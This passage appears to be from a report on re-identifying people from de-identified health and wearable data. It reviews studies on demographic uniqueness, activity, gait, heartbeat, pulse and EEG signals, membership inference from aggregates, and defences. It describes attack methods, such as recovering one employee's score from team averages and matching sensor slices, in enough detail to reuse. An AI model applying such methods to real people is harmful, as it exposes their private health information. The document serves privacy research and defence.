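*ξ* is the chance that nobody else shares the combination, and *κ* is the chance that a match is the right person. *κ* is higher because a guess between two people who share the same facts is still right half the time. For Weld, Rocher and colleagues estimated *ξ* at 58%, which implies that about 0.54 other people, on average, would have had the same three facts. That gives a *κ* of 77%, the chance that Sweeney's match was correct. If the insurance file had also recorded that Weld had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

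These are estimates of how distinctive people are. To identify someone, an attacker also needs the same facts from a source that includes names. Few people could obtain 15 of these facts about a stranger, but an employer could obtain several about its own staff.

### Matching people by their activity

Na, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, tested whether activity records could identify people in this way. They used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), in which the US government examines a sample of residents and publishes the results without names. Between 2003 and 2006, each participant wore an accelerometer on the right hip for a week. Participants were supposed to wear it whenever they were awake, so the study tested daytime activity, not sleep.

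The device recorded the intensity of movement every minute. Na and colleagues added these readings up into 20-minute blocks, giving 72 numbers a day for each of 14,451 people. They left out the weekend because people behave differently then. They trained their models on each person's activity from Monday to Wednesday, together with six demographic facts: age, sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. They then gave the models the same six facts with the activity from Thursday and Friday, and tested whether the models could match each person's data to the right record number. The record number stood in for a name, and the researchers did not try to identify anyone.

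The best method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It matched 94.9% of the 4,720 adults in the 2003–2004 data. Results for the same adults with less information show where that figure comes from:

| Information available | Adults matched correctly |
|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 0.02% |
| Activity in 20-minute blocks | 5.9% |
| Activity, age and sex | 32.0% |
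| Six demographic facts, no activity | 81% |
| Six demographic facts and daily activity totals | 87.0% |
| Six demographic facts and activity in 20-minute blocks | 94.9% |

The demographic facts accounted for most of the successful matches. Na and colleagues built a separate model for each combination of the six facts, which narrowed down the candidates before the activity data was used. A program that gives the same answer for everyone who shares a combination is right about exactly one of them, so a success rate of 81% implies about 3,800 different combinations among 4,720 people. Most of the adults had a combination that no one else shared, and anyone who knew the six facts could have picked them out without the activity data.

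Activity data alone matched about 280 of the 4,720 adults (6%), while random guessing would match one on average. The other method that Na and colleagues tried, a linear support vector machine, did no better than chance with activity data alone.

Activity was much more useful once other facts had reduced the number of candidates. It was poor at finding one person among thousands but fairly good at choosing among a few dozen. Adding it to demographics raised the success rate from 81% to almost 95%, which removed nearly three quarters of the errors. The adults' ages spanned roughly 70 years, so age in whole years and sex make about 140 combinations, and these two facts alone could match only about 3% of people. Adding activity raised this to 32%.

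The children's results fit this explanation. Children hardly differ in education, and the six facts alone matched only about 62% of them in the same survey round. Adding activity data raised the figure to 87.4%, a much larger gain than for adults.

In the table, daily activity totals alone matched only 0.23% of adults, but all six facts together still matched 87% when the activity was blurred this way. Keeping the detailed activity and removing the other four facts reduced the success rate to 32%. A company would therefore protect people in a file like this more by deleting income, education, ethnicity and country of birth than by making the sensor data coarser. Deleting those facts might not hide them completely, because models such as SensorFM can partly infer details like employment from the recordings.

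Later writers have sometimes left out the role of the demographic facts. *Privacy and artificial intelligence*, a 2021 ethics paper, cites Na and colleagues for an algorithm that re-identified 85.6% of adults "despite data aggregation and removal of protected health information". That figure is for the weaker of the two methods, and the passage omits that demographics alone matched 81%.

### The employer who already has the names

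Na and colleagues describe how an employer could carry out such an attack. In their example, a health-care organisation runs a weight-loss programme and stores participants' activity data with their medical records. An employer runs a wellness programme in which staff share activity data in return for cheaper health insurance, so it holds their activity and demographic data under their names. If the health-care organisation gives the employer a de-identified copy of its data, the employer can look for its staff in the copy and read their medical records. The researchers note that their procedure uses nothing that Safe Harbor forbids, and that the survey had about as many participants as a medium-sized company has employees.

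Matching records was easier in the experiment than it would be in this scenario, partly because both halves of the data came from the same survey, so the six facts agreed perfectly. An employer knows a worker's salary but often not the household's income, and a hospital may have recorded education or ethnicity differently. A single mismatch could lead to a search in the wrong group.

The main test also used closed-set matching, meaning everyone the program looked for was among the candidates. In open-set matching, the program must also recognise when a person is absent. Na and colleagues tried a mild version, in which a quarter of the people in the test file had no counterpart in the training file. The success rate was still 90.5%, counting correct answers of "no match". They expect accuracy to fall substantially as the overlap between the files shrinks. If an employer with 500 workers searched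 the files of a large health system, nearly all of the records would belong to people who don't work there.

Oura also has about a thousand times as many members as there were adults in the experiment, so many members would share all six facts with other members. Telling them apart would depend much more on their activity.

The real attack could be easier in one respect, however. Na and colleagues always compared different days, so their program had to recognise a person's habits. If Palmer's watch sent the same week of data to her employer and to a health-care organisation, both would have identical numbers for her. The employer could then find her record by searching for the same sequence of step counts, without machine learning or demographic facts. Removing dates, as Safe Harbor requires, would not prevent this, because the sequence would stay the same.

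The researchers mention another limitation of the activity results. Some of the matching may have depended on daily rhythm, because all times were local and people get up and go to bed at characteristic hours. If so, a similar attack could work on sleep data, but the experiment didn't test that.

### What a raw signal adds

A 20-minute total contains much less information than the raw signal from a modern watch. *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu, 2025) used recordings from later rounds of the same survey, in which participants wore the device on the wrist and it took 80 readings a second. The researchers wanted to know whether each person has a recognisable walk, since a change in it might be an early sign of illness or of a risk of falling. Anyone can download the raw recordings from the survey's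 website.

Their program finds the walking in a week of each person's recordings and takes three minutes of it. For every second, it compares the acceleration at each moment with the acceleration 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 seconds earlier, and counts how often each pair of values occurs. The resulting 432 counts describe the rhythm and force of the person's steps. The researchers then train a separate model for each participant to distinguish that person's walking from other people's.

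Koffman and colleagues highlight that their model ranked the correct person in the top 1% of candidates 96% of the time. With 13,367 participants, that is a list of about 134 people. The model's first choice was correct for 34% of participants, and the best variant reached 41%. The tests randomly split seconds from the whole week between training and testing, so the model often trained and tested on pieces of the same walk, with the same shoes and the device in the same position on the wrist.

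An attacker would more often have recordings from different days. When Koffman and colleagues trained on one day and tested on a later one, with 10,770 people, the first choice was correct for at most 5.2% of them, and the correct person ranked in the top 1% for at most 32%. Guessing would find the right person about 0.01% of the time, so a recognisable walk persists from day to day, but three minutes of walking would rarely identify someone among thousands.

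In groups of 100 people, using 30 minutes of walking instead of three minutes raised the accuracy of identifying someone across separate days from 28% to 59%. Among 1,541 people with 30 minutes of clearly detected walking, accuracy was 27%. A watch company has months of walking data for each customer and might identify people more accurately.

Koffman and colleagues did not give their models anyone's age or sex. For a third of participants, the correct match was among the top 1% of candidates, a list of about 108 people, and knowing age and sex would probably have narrowed that list to a few. Na and colleagues likewise found that a weak identifier became much stronger when combined with ordinary facts.

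### How often real attacks succeed

These experiments show what someone with suitable data could do, but not how often anyone does it. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, screened about 1,500 articles for cases where someone had re-identified people. They found 14, six of which involved health data. On average, the attackers re-identified 26% of the records, and 34% in the attacks on health data.

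Those averages are very uncertain. Many of the attacks were on small datasets, and the 95% confidence interval for health data runs from 0 to 74%. Twelve of the 14 attacks were on data that had not been de-identified to an accepted standard. The file with Weld's record, for example, still contained full birth dates and ZIP codes. Only one attack was on health data that met the Safe Harbor standard. That attack, a test commissioned by HHS, correctly identified 2 of 15,000 people, or 0.013%.

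That figure is good evidence that Safe Harbor can make ordinary records hard to match, but much weaker evidence about wearable data. The review covered articles up to October 2010, before smart rings and most smartwatches existed, and removing 18 identifiers protects a short list of diagnoses better than a file with thousands of readings per person. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge how well de-identification works.

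Published cases may also be a poor guide to the real number of attacks. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks, and they usually want to publish a success. People with worse motives have good reason to keep quiet. El Emam and colleagues mention an anecdote about a banker who compared loan customers with a cancer registry to find out which of them were ill. Whether or not this happened, such a case would be unlikely to appear in a journal.

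The reviewers had a professional interest in the answer, since all of them advised governments and companies on de-identification. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company, which the original declaration had omitted. This doesn't make their count wrong, and they also reported high success rates for poorly protected data. But much of the reassuring evidence comes from a small group of researchers. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to identify 500 US patients from an anonymised report on an eye-drop trial. The attempt produced six suspected matches. El Emam was one of the researchers, and others worked for Privacy Analytics and the drug company Novartis.

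Newer searches have not found many more attacks on patients. *Global healthcare fairness*, a 2022 paper that argues for more data sharing, searched the literature and world news and found few reports of people being publicly identified from health data. Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, searched publications up to November 2024 and found so few attempts on patient data that they had to include other kinds of data. Rocher and colleagues do cite a successful attack. In 2016 the Australian health department published de-identified medical records covering 10% of the population, and researchers re-identified records from that release six weeks later.

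There are few new tests, so old ones are still very influential. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, from 2025, still relies on the 2011 review and its figure of 0.013%. It also argues that data holders can protect records by keeping them in a secure system where only approved researchers can work and nobody can bring in a second dataset to match. This would stop an ordinary linkage attack even if every record were unique.

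But such a system protects people only while the data stay inside it. In April 2026, news reports revealed that sellers had listed de-identified UK Biobank participant data on commercial platforms overseas. The UK Biobank had supplied wrist recordings for Sensori. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that institutions must keep track of what happens to data after release, as well as checking researchers beforehand. The incident was a leak of nameless records, not a re-identification. But people who never agreed to any research rules, including the promise not to match records, may have been able to obtain the data.

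Data holders still lack a good way to estimate the re-identification risk of recordings from the body, such as movement, pulse or heartbeat. Behre and colleagues propose a score that combines how distinctive the records are, what outsiders know, who might attack and how well the holder protects the data. But they left signal data out of this first version because it was too complex, so the score can't yet rate these recordings.

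## Heartbeat, pulse and brain-wave recordings as identifiers

Recordings from the body are hard to rate for re-identification risk, partly because the signal itself can identify people. The shape of a heartbeat, a pulse wave or a brain rhythm differs between people, and some of that difference lasts for months or longer. A file with no names, ages or dates may therefore still contain something that works a little like a fingerprint. How well it identifies someone depends on the signal, the time between recordings and the number of people being compared.

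### Why the signals differ between people

In an ECG, each heartbeat appears as a small bump as the electrical signal spreads through the heart's upper chambers, a tall spike as it spreads through the lower chambers, and a broader bump as the lower chambers reset. The height, width and spacing of these features depend on the heart's size, its position in the chest and the signal's route through the muscle, all of which usually change slowly in adults. A faster heart rate shortens the gaps between beats more than it changes the shape of each beat. Disease, drugs or a different electrode position can change the shape considerably.

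*Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which a program trained on the heartbeats of five firefighters recognised them from single beats with near-perfect accuracy up to six months later. Picking the right person out of five is easier than searching a large database, but the test shows that the shape of the firefighters' heartbeats persisted.

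A pulse wave also depends on the blood vessels between the heart and the sensor. Each beat sends a pressure wave down the arteries, and part of the wave bounces back, which often gives the pulse a second, smaller peak. The size and timing of this peak depend partly on how stiff the arteries are. But an optical sensor also responds to movement, skin temperature and the fit of the strap, and these can change within minutes.

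EEG sensors pick up the activity of large groups of brain cells through the skull, so the recording depends on both the anatomy of the head and the brain's rhythms. During light non-REM sleep, the brain produces spindles, short bursts of roughly 11 to 16 waves a second, whose frequency and strength vary from person to person. Sleep researchers have recorded small groups of healthy adults over several nights and found that one person's recordings resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's, particularly in the spindle range. These studies did not test whether one sleeper could be picked out from thousands.

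In *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) tested whether waking EEG can identify people across sessions. They used recordings of 54 people who imagined moving a hand in two separate sessions. Their best program, trained on one session, matched 90.8% of the short recordings from the other session to the right person, compared with 1.85% for guessing. The recordings used 20 electrodes, far more than a sleep headband has.

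### Unlocking a watch by pulse

Some researchers want smartwatches to unlock when they recognise their owner's pulse. Unlocking a watch this way and finding someone's pulse in a file without names both depend on pulses differing from person to person. Unlocking is easier, because the watch only has to compare the wearer's pulse with the owner's.

*Know Me by My Pulse* (Shao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a wristband system that identifies its wearer from the pulse wave, tested on 26 people. From four seconds of signal, it identified the wearer correctly 88% of the time, wrongly rejected them about 12% of the time, and wrongly accepted someone else 0.48% of the time. The band took 25 optical readings a second, far fewer than most earlier systems, but accuracy dropped sharply at 20. A company that stores the pulse wave in fairly low detail may therefore still have a usable identifier,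 whereas a daily summary of heart rate doesn't contain the shape of the wave.

The pulse was much harder to recognise on another day. In *Exploring Reliable PPG Authentication on Smartwatches in Daily Scenarios*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set to accept strangers as often as it rejects the owner. Guessing gives 50%. The best result was 3.5% for people doing ten everyday activities, after the program discarded about three quarters of the samples as too noisy. The researchers then recorded 32 people sitting still on five consecutive days. When they compared six-second samples taken one day apart, the equal error rate was 26.1%. At three days apart, it was 33.2% with their best model.

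Much of what makes a pulse recognisable in short wrist recordings may therefore be gone by the next day. Other systems have lost less accuracy between sessions, including one cited by Shao and colleagues that was 98% accurate within a single session and 87.1% across two. Ruth Palmer's ring records her for hours every night while she hardly moves. Averaging thousands of heartbeats should remove much of the noise, so her ring company could probably recognise her more reliably than a six-second test suggests. It would still have to account for changes in her health, her temperature and the fit of the ring.

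### What 72 studies found

Chikwetu and colleagues searched for studies that had used wearable signals to identify people or verify their identity. Of the 17,625 results, 72 studies met their criteria. Of these, 57 reported a correct identification rate, the share of attempts in which the program chose the right person. The rate was between 86% and 100% in all but four.

The programs often needed very little data. About half the studies reported the minimum, which ranged from 1 to 300 seconds. In one study of 46 people, two seconds of EEG from a single-electrode headset were enough to identify the wearer in 95% of attempts. In another, 33 people wore clothing with a built-in ECG sensor for six weeks, and ten heartbeats were enough to identify them with 96% accuracy.

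However, these rates come from small groups. The ECG studies had 15 participants on average and the EEG studies had 20. Only four of the 72 studies had more than 100 participants, and the largest had 421. Those four gave results similar to the others, which is some evidence that identification still works in somewhat larger groups. The selection of studies may also have raised the average, because studies had to demonstrate identification or authentication to be included, so failed attempts may have been left out. Chikwetu and colleagues checked for publication bias and reported finding none.

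The review also cites a much larger study of hospital ECGs from 40,000 patients, which reached 94.6%. This is the strongest sign that ECG could identify people in large groups. But a hospital ECG records twelve views of the heart, while a watch records one. The review also doesn't give the time between the compared recordings, and the pulse experiments show how much a single day can matter.

### Matching slices of a smartwatch recording

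Most of these systems need examples of each person's signal for training. *Slice it up* (Lange, Schreieder and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that needs no training. The attacker has a short smartwatch recording from a known person and wants to find that person in a file without names.

The program cuts each recording in the file into overlapping slices as long as the sample. It compares the sample with every slice by dynamic time warping, a method that stretches or squeezes parts of one series until it lines up with the other as well as possible. The differences that remain are the distance between the two. Each person's score is the distance of their closest slice:

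$$D(A,T)=\min_{j}\,\min_{\phi}\sum_{(i,k)\in\phi} d(a_i,\,t_{j,k})$$

Here *A* is the attacker's sample, *T* is one person's recording, *j* numbers the slices of that recording, *φ* is a way of lining up the sample with a slice, and *d* is the difference between two readings. The program averages the scores from the watch's sensors, which record pulse, movement, skin temperature and sweating, and chooses the person with the lowest average.

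Samples of 16 seconds were enough to match all 15 real people correctly. To test a larger group, Lange and colleagues used a generative model to create 10,000 artificial people from the data of those 15. The attack again found the right person every time, but needed about nine minutes of data. Searching all 10,000 took about two minutes on one processor core.

These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the program may have recognised the conditions of the recording session more than the person's body. The researchers cut each sample out of the same recording that the program then had to find, discarding only a short stretch on either side, so the strap position and the room were the same for both. In the main tests they also reduced the signals a thousandfold, to about one value per sensor every 16 seconds. Individual heartbeats disappear at that resolution, so the program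 can't have recognised the shape of anyone's pulse. Using skin temperature alone, it matched 99.6% of the samples from the 15 real people.

This is still a danger when a named sample and a nameless file come from the same session. If Palmer shared twenty minutes of sensor data from a bike ride under her own name, someone could use it to find the rest of that ride in a research file. Lange and colleagues also tested cases where only half or an eighth of the people were in both datasets. By setting a maximum distance for a match, they could perfectly separate true matches from people who were missing from the other dataset. But an attacker would have to guess a suitable limit, and the best limit sometimes differed between real and artificial data.

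### Matching heartbeats when some people are absent

For *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) combined five public ECG datasets, covering 109 people according to the abstract and 106 according to the paper's own list. The researchers, a different group from the one that built Sensori, cut the recordings into eight-second pieces and trained a neural network to recognise the people in the attacker's collection.

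For each new piece of a heartbeat recording, the network gives every known person a probability and picks the person with the highest. This always produces a name, even if the heartbeat belongs to someone who is not one of them. A second stage therefore returns "unknown" if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Wang and colleagues emphasise an accuracy of 85%. Accuracy was 86% when the attacker had training data for everyone in the target file, and 74% in the test they describe as realistic, in which some people were absent from the attacker's collection. At the threshold they recommend, the program wrongly matched 15.6% of the people outside the collection to someone in it, and missed 12.8% of the people who were in it.

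The 15.6% error rate would be a serious problem for a real attacker. Suppose an employer has named ECGs of 1,000 people, ten of whom are in a research file without names. At these error rates, the program would accept about nine of the ten, along with 154 of the 990 who aren't in the file. Only about 5% of the claimed matches could be right, and the employer would need further information to tell which ones.

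There are also reasons to doubt the exact figures. A stricter threshold should reduce false matches but miss more people who are in the file. In these results both errors fall as the threshold rises, which a change of threshold alone can't cause. The attacker's training data came from the same public datasets as the test data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a watch ECG would match a hospital ECG from two years earlier. Of the 106 listed people, 84 came from datasets of patients with abnormal heart rhythms or heart failure, whose heartbeats may be easier or harder to recognise than a healthy person's.

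Wang told Help Net Security, in *Your heartbeat could reveal your identity, even in anonymized datasets*, that the group had since carried out similar attacks on pulse recordings from a smartphone dataset, with comparable success. Wang considered the current risk from EEG lower because the available datasets are smaller and more varied.

### More candidates, more false matches

Many of the experiments used closed-set matching among a few dozen people. A smart-ring company has millions of customers, and even a low error rate per comparison produces many errors over millions of comparisons.

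Suppose a program wrongly declares a match between two different people in 0.1% of comparisons, and always recognises the right person. If several candidates match and the attacker picks one of them at random, the chance of picking the right one follows the same formula as *κ* in the analysis of demographic facts, with the false-match rate in place of *p*:

| Candidates | Expected false matches | Chance that the chosen match is right |
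|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A program with a false-match rate of 0.1% would look excellent in a laboratory with 100 volunteers but be almost useless for finding one person among a million. Measured rates are often higher. At the 0.48% that Shao and colleagues report, searching Oura's 5 million members would produce about 24,000 false matches.

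An attacker with more data can reduce these errors. Requiring three separate pulse samples to match would cut the false-match rate from 0.48% to about one in nine million, or fewer than one false match among 5 million people, if the errors were independent. They are unlikely to be, because a stranger whose arteries happen to produce a pulse like Palmer's in one sample will resemble her in the next too. Programs can also rank candidates by similarity instead of accepting or rejecting each one, but a stranger is more likely to rank first as the number of candidates grows. In the walking experiment by Koffman and colleagues, accuracy across days was much lower among thousands of people than in groups of 100.

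Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, developed a mathematical model with two adjustable numbers to forecast how *κ*, the share of people a technique identifies correctly, changes as the number of people grows. They present it as a way to explain why identification systems can do well in laboratory tests and then fail in practice. Researchers who report 95% accuracy among 40 people could use such a model to estimate accuracy among 40,000 or 4 million, which would better indicate the risk to customers.

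However, a larger dataset doesn't always provide much protection. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) examined three months of location data and found that the risk fell only slowly as the dataset grew. Location data may be a special case, since each new place a person visits rules out more candidates, while another thousand heartbeats mostly repeat the same shape. But months of sleep recordings also contain details that change, such as each night's bedtime, and these could rule out candidates in the same way.

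Other information can reduce the number of candidates before the program compares any signals. If age, sex and region narrow a search from 5 million people to 2,000, a false-match rate of 0.1% produces about two false matches instead of 5,000. Activity records likewise identified people much better once other facts had narrowed the search.

### Matches without a name

In most of these experiments, programs matched one nameless recording to another and researchers checked the answer against a code number, so nobody learned anyone's name. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, call this pseudo-reidentification, which they define as detecting patterns that are unique to someone without linking them to a specific person. They write that such a link is possible only if identifying information turns up elsewhere, and that the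 ECG studies they reviewed all used public databases that contained no such information. Chikwetu and colleagues likewise write that matching data alone is not re-identification.

An attacker who has only two nameless files can't get a name from either, but matching them can still do harm. If one file contains Palmer's diagnoses and the other her age, region and income, the combined record may contain enough ordinary facts to identify her without any further biosignals.

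The main objection to this reassuring argument is that ring companies and hospitals already hold large numbers of named recordings. Hallaj and colleagues warn that companies which know people's identities could misuse the recordings, that data could leak, and that data brokers could combine fragments from several sources. Chikwetu and colleagues describe an employer learning that an employee has HIV through data from a stroke-prevention study. These scenarios are plausible, though none is a documented attack. But the number of named recordings is growing with sales of wearables, so the recordings needed for re-identification are becoming easier to obtain.

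An attacker wouldn't necessarily have to invent software for matching ECGs, because it also has legitimate uses. *ElectroCardioGuard* (2023) describes a neural network that helps hospitals detect ECGs filed under the wrong patient by judging whether two recordings come from the same person. Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data*, studied whether someone could misuse such comparisons to identify people in anonymised research databases.

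### Adding noise

A data holder could add random noise to a recording to hide the details that identify someone, but the noise can also hide the details that make the recording useful.

Lange and colleagues measured both effects on their 15 real people. Without noise, their best attack matched everyone, and a separate program that detected stress from the signals had an F1 score of 0.88. With a moderate amount of noise, the stress score fell to 0.71. The attack then succeeded 25% of the time if it used all sensors equally and 42% if the attacker knew which sensors worked best, compared with 7% expected from guessing. Even when the researchers added so much noise that stress detection became useless, the attack succeeded 12 to 16% of the time.

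Adding noise to the ECGs worked less well for Wang and colleagues, whose program still matched 72% of the pieces correctly. They concluded that simple noise is not an effective defence, but they didn't measure how it affected the medical value of the recordings. The two results are hard to compare because the signals and attacks were different. An attack that depends on a sensor's slow drift may be easier to disrupt than one trained to recognise the shape of a heartbeat.

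Differential privacy, which adds noise with a formal privacy guarantee, suits this purpose poorly. Yang and Ardakanian (2025) explain in *CLOAK* that it is usually meant to hide whether one person's data affected a group statistic or a model. When the data holder releases one person's whole recording, there is no group to hide in, and the noise suppresses both useful and private information. Muhaimin and Nagarajan tried it on EEG from nine people. A program then classified four imagined movements with only 29 to 36% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, and attackers could still identify people more often than by chance.

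### Removing the identifying part

A more selective defence changes only the features that reveal identity. Muhaimin and Nagarajan developed one for EEG. Each person has a characteristic pattern in how the signals from different electrodes vary together, and a characteristic spread around that pattern. Their method adjusts each recording to bring both closer to the group average. It needs no machine-learning model, and the data holder can calculate the adjustment from one session and apply it to later ones.

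They tested it on the 54 people described above and on the other nine:

| | 9 people | 54 people |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack before the change | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Best attack after the change | 15.6% | 9.9% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 1.9% |
| Imagined movements decoded before | 71.9% | 65.1% |
| Imagined movements decoded after | 64.9% | 63.0% |

The defence removed about a seventh of the decoder's accuracy above guessing in both datasets. Guessing alone would correctly decode 25% of the movements in the smaller dataset and 50% in the larger one, so the loss in usefulness looks smaller if guessing is ignored, especially for the larger group.

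The table covers only attacks that use the relationships between electrodes, and those relationships are what the method changes. When Muhaimin and Nagarajan tried a neural network that reads the signal directly, it still identified people 83% of the time in the smaller group and 38% in the larger one. An older defence reduced identification by that neural network from 69% to 9%, but had almost no effect on the attacks that use the relationships between electrodes. It is not yet known whether one release can resist both kinds of attack. A data holder who tests a defence against only one kind could therefore badly overestimate how well it works.

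In the Help Net Security interview, Wang similarly proposed altering only the parts of ECG and pulse signals that reveal the most about identity. The group is trying to do this with generative AI, but the same part of a heartbeat can reveal both identity and disease. If an unusually wide spike in Palmer's ECG is both its most recognisable feature and a sign of a heart problem, removing it would protect her identity but hide the problem from her doctor.

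Yang and Ardakanian address a different risk: a company may infer private facts about a customer it already knows. Their program rewrites sensor data on the user's own device before sending it, so that a service can still recognise activities such as walking but finds it harder to infer facts such as the user's age. The user has to choose in advance which facts to hide. This may work for age or sex, but a customer can't easily list every disease that a future model might detect.

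### Restricting who gets the recordings

Data holders can also leave the signal intact and limit who may use it. Hallaj and colleagues describe three levels of access. With open sharing, anyone can download the data. With controlled access, a committee reviews each application. With an enclave, approved researchers can use the data only inside a secure system. Enclaves protect people best, but they are the most expensive option, make it harder to combine studies and can exclude researchers who lack the right affiliation or skills. Hallaj and colleagues give no figures for these drawbacks or for how many attacks each level prevents.

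AI-READI, a US diabetes study that collects ECGs, activity data and other measurements, tries to balance data sharing with privacy. Its public dataset leaves out sex, ethnicity and ZIP code, which makes it harder to narrow down whose record it is. Users must log in with a verified identity and accept a licence that forbids re-identification. The project's website publishes users' names and what they plan to do with the data, and each downloaded file contains a hidden mark that shows who received it. By April 2025, users had accessed the dataset 422 times.

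These rules discourage misuse and make a leak easier to trace, but the heartbeat recordings are just as recognisable if a copy is leaked, as the UK Biobank records were.

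## What group statistics reveal about individuals

A data holder can publish only figures about groups instead of restricting who gets the recordings. An employer's dashboard may show a team's average sleep, a ring company may rank cities by bedtime, and researchers may publish the average heart rate of people with a disease. These figures contain no individual records that someone could match to a person. But each person's data shifts the group's average slightly, and someone who already knows enough about the person or the rest of the group can sometimes use the average to infer something about the person.

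Companies use "aggregated" for two different operations. One adds up a single person's readings over time, as in the 20-minute activity blocks of the US health survey, and still leaves one record per person. The other averages readings over many people and replaces their records with a single figure.

### Finding one score by subtraction

Suppose the 12 people on Ruth Palmer's team wear rings through a workplace programme, and a dashboard shows their average predicted risk of a disease. In May the average is 20%. Palmer then moves to another department, and in June the average for the other 11 is 18%. Her manager can multiply each average by the number of people and subtract:

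$$12 \times 20 - 11 \times 18 = 240 - 198 = 42$$

Palmer's score was 42%, more than twice the team's average.

A common safeguard is to hide averages for groups below a minimum size, such as ten people. But the rule checks each group separately, so a manager can still compare the averages of two permitted groups that differ by one person and work out that person's figure. Raising the minimum to 100 doesn't solve the problem, since a group of 101 and a group of 100 can also differ by one person. The manager can make this comparison even if nobody leaves the team. For example, if only one member is over 45 and the dashboard can filter by age, the manager can compare the average for everyone with the average for the younger members.

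The answer is exact only if the other scores stay the same and the dashboard shows precise figures. If it rounds to whole percentages, the result can be wrong by up to 11.5 points, so the manager would learn only that Palmer's score was between about 30% and 54%, which is still well above average. With groups of 1,001 and 1,000 people, the same rounding could shift the result by 1,000 points, making it useless. Changes in the other scores also cause errors. If each of the other 11 rose by one point between May and June, the manager's estimate for Palmer would be 11 points too low. Subtraction therefore works best on small groups and on figures that change slowly, such as a long-term disease risk.

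A company could refuse to show averages for two groups that overlap too much, but the other 11 members of Palmer's team could still pool their own scores and calculate hers from a single team average.

### Detecting a person in thousands of averages

In membership inference, someone compares many different averages for one group with a person's own data to work out whether that person is in the group. This can work without a second, nearly identical group.

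Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, developed a method for forensic laboratories to test whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample that many people have touched. Hundreds of thousands of points in the genome have two common variants, A and B. Everyone has two copies of each point, so a person's share of variant A is 0%, 50% or 100%, while a group's share can be anything from 0% to 100%.

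The method needs the person's own genetic data, the group's average at each point, and the averages of a reference population with similar ancestry. At each point *j*, it calculates:

$$D_j = |Y_j - P_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$$

*Y* is the person's share of variant A, *P* is the reference population's and *M* is the group's. If Palmer's share is 100%, the reference population's is 50% and the group's is 50.4%, then *D* is 50 minus 49.6, or 0.4 points. The group is slightly closer to Palmer than the reference population is, which could easily be chance. But if she is in the group, small shifts towards her recur across the genome, whereas if she isn't, the shifts tend to cancel out. Homer and colleagues combined all *s* points into one test:

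$$T = \frac{\text{mean}(D)}{\text{SD}(D)/\sqrt{s}}$$

With more points, the test can detect a smaller average shift. In simulations, 10,000 to 50,000 points were enough to detect a person who contributed between 10% and 0.1% of the DNA. The researchers also mixed real DNA samples in the laboratory. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor, including people whose share was only about 0.2%, with no false positives. A parent's genetic data could also reveal that a son or daughter had contributed.

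Many genetic studies published averages of this kind for patients with a particular disease, partly to keep individual data hidden. But proving that someone was in the patient group would reveal their diagnosis. According to *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018), the US National Institutes of Health responded by removing such averages from public websites.

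A simplified calculation helps show when wearable averages would carry the same risk as genetic averages. If someone has *s* independent averages for a group of *N* people, a member's presence stands out from chance by about √(*s*/*N*) standard deviations. With 50,000 genetic points and 1,000 people, that is about 7, which is almost impossible by chance. A dashboard showing ten averages a night would provide 3,650 in a year. The result would be about 17 for a team of 12, but 0.6 for a group of 10,000, which is indistinguishable from chance.

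The true values for wearables would be lower, because one person's nights resemble each other. If Palmer always goes to bed late, her 200th late night adds little evidence. The person checking would also need Palmer's own figures for the same nights, perhaps from an app where she shares them.

### Counts of people in places

Researchers have tested membership inference more thoroughly on location data. Phone companies and apps publish or sell hourly counts of people in each area, and Canada's public health agency used such counts to study movement during the COVID-19 pandemic.

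In *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017), Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro carried out the first such test, using data from London's transport network and San Francisco taxis. They trained a program to tell whether a set of counts included a particular person, and measured its success by AUROC, which here compares counts that include the person with counts that don't. AUROC was 0.83 for groups of 100 when the attacker knew the movements of some of the users, including the target. It reached 1.0 for groups of up to 9,500, but only when the attacker had earlier counts for the same groups and already knew whether the target had been in them.

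Few attackers have such information. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes an attack that requires knowing only some of the target's own movements. A program uses the published counts to estimate which places are busy at what times and how active people are. It then creates artificial people who fit these patterns and sorts them into pairs of groups that are identical except that one includes the target. By comparing the two groups in each pair, the program learns how the target changes the counts.

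On groups of 1,000 people, the attack reached an AUROC of 0.99, both with phone records from a Latin American city and with location-tagged tweets from Milan. The phone data covered about 500 areas and 720 hours, or 360,000 counts for 1,000 people, so most counts were very small. In some cases, an attacker doesn't need machine learning. If the attacker knows the target was in an area at 15:00 and the published count for that area and hour is zero, the target isn't in the group.

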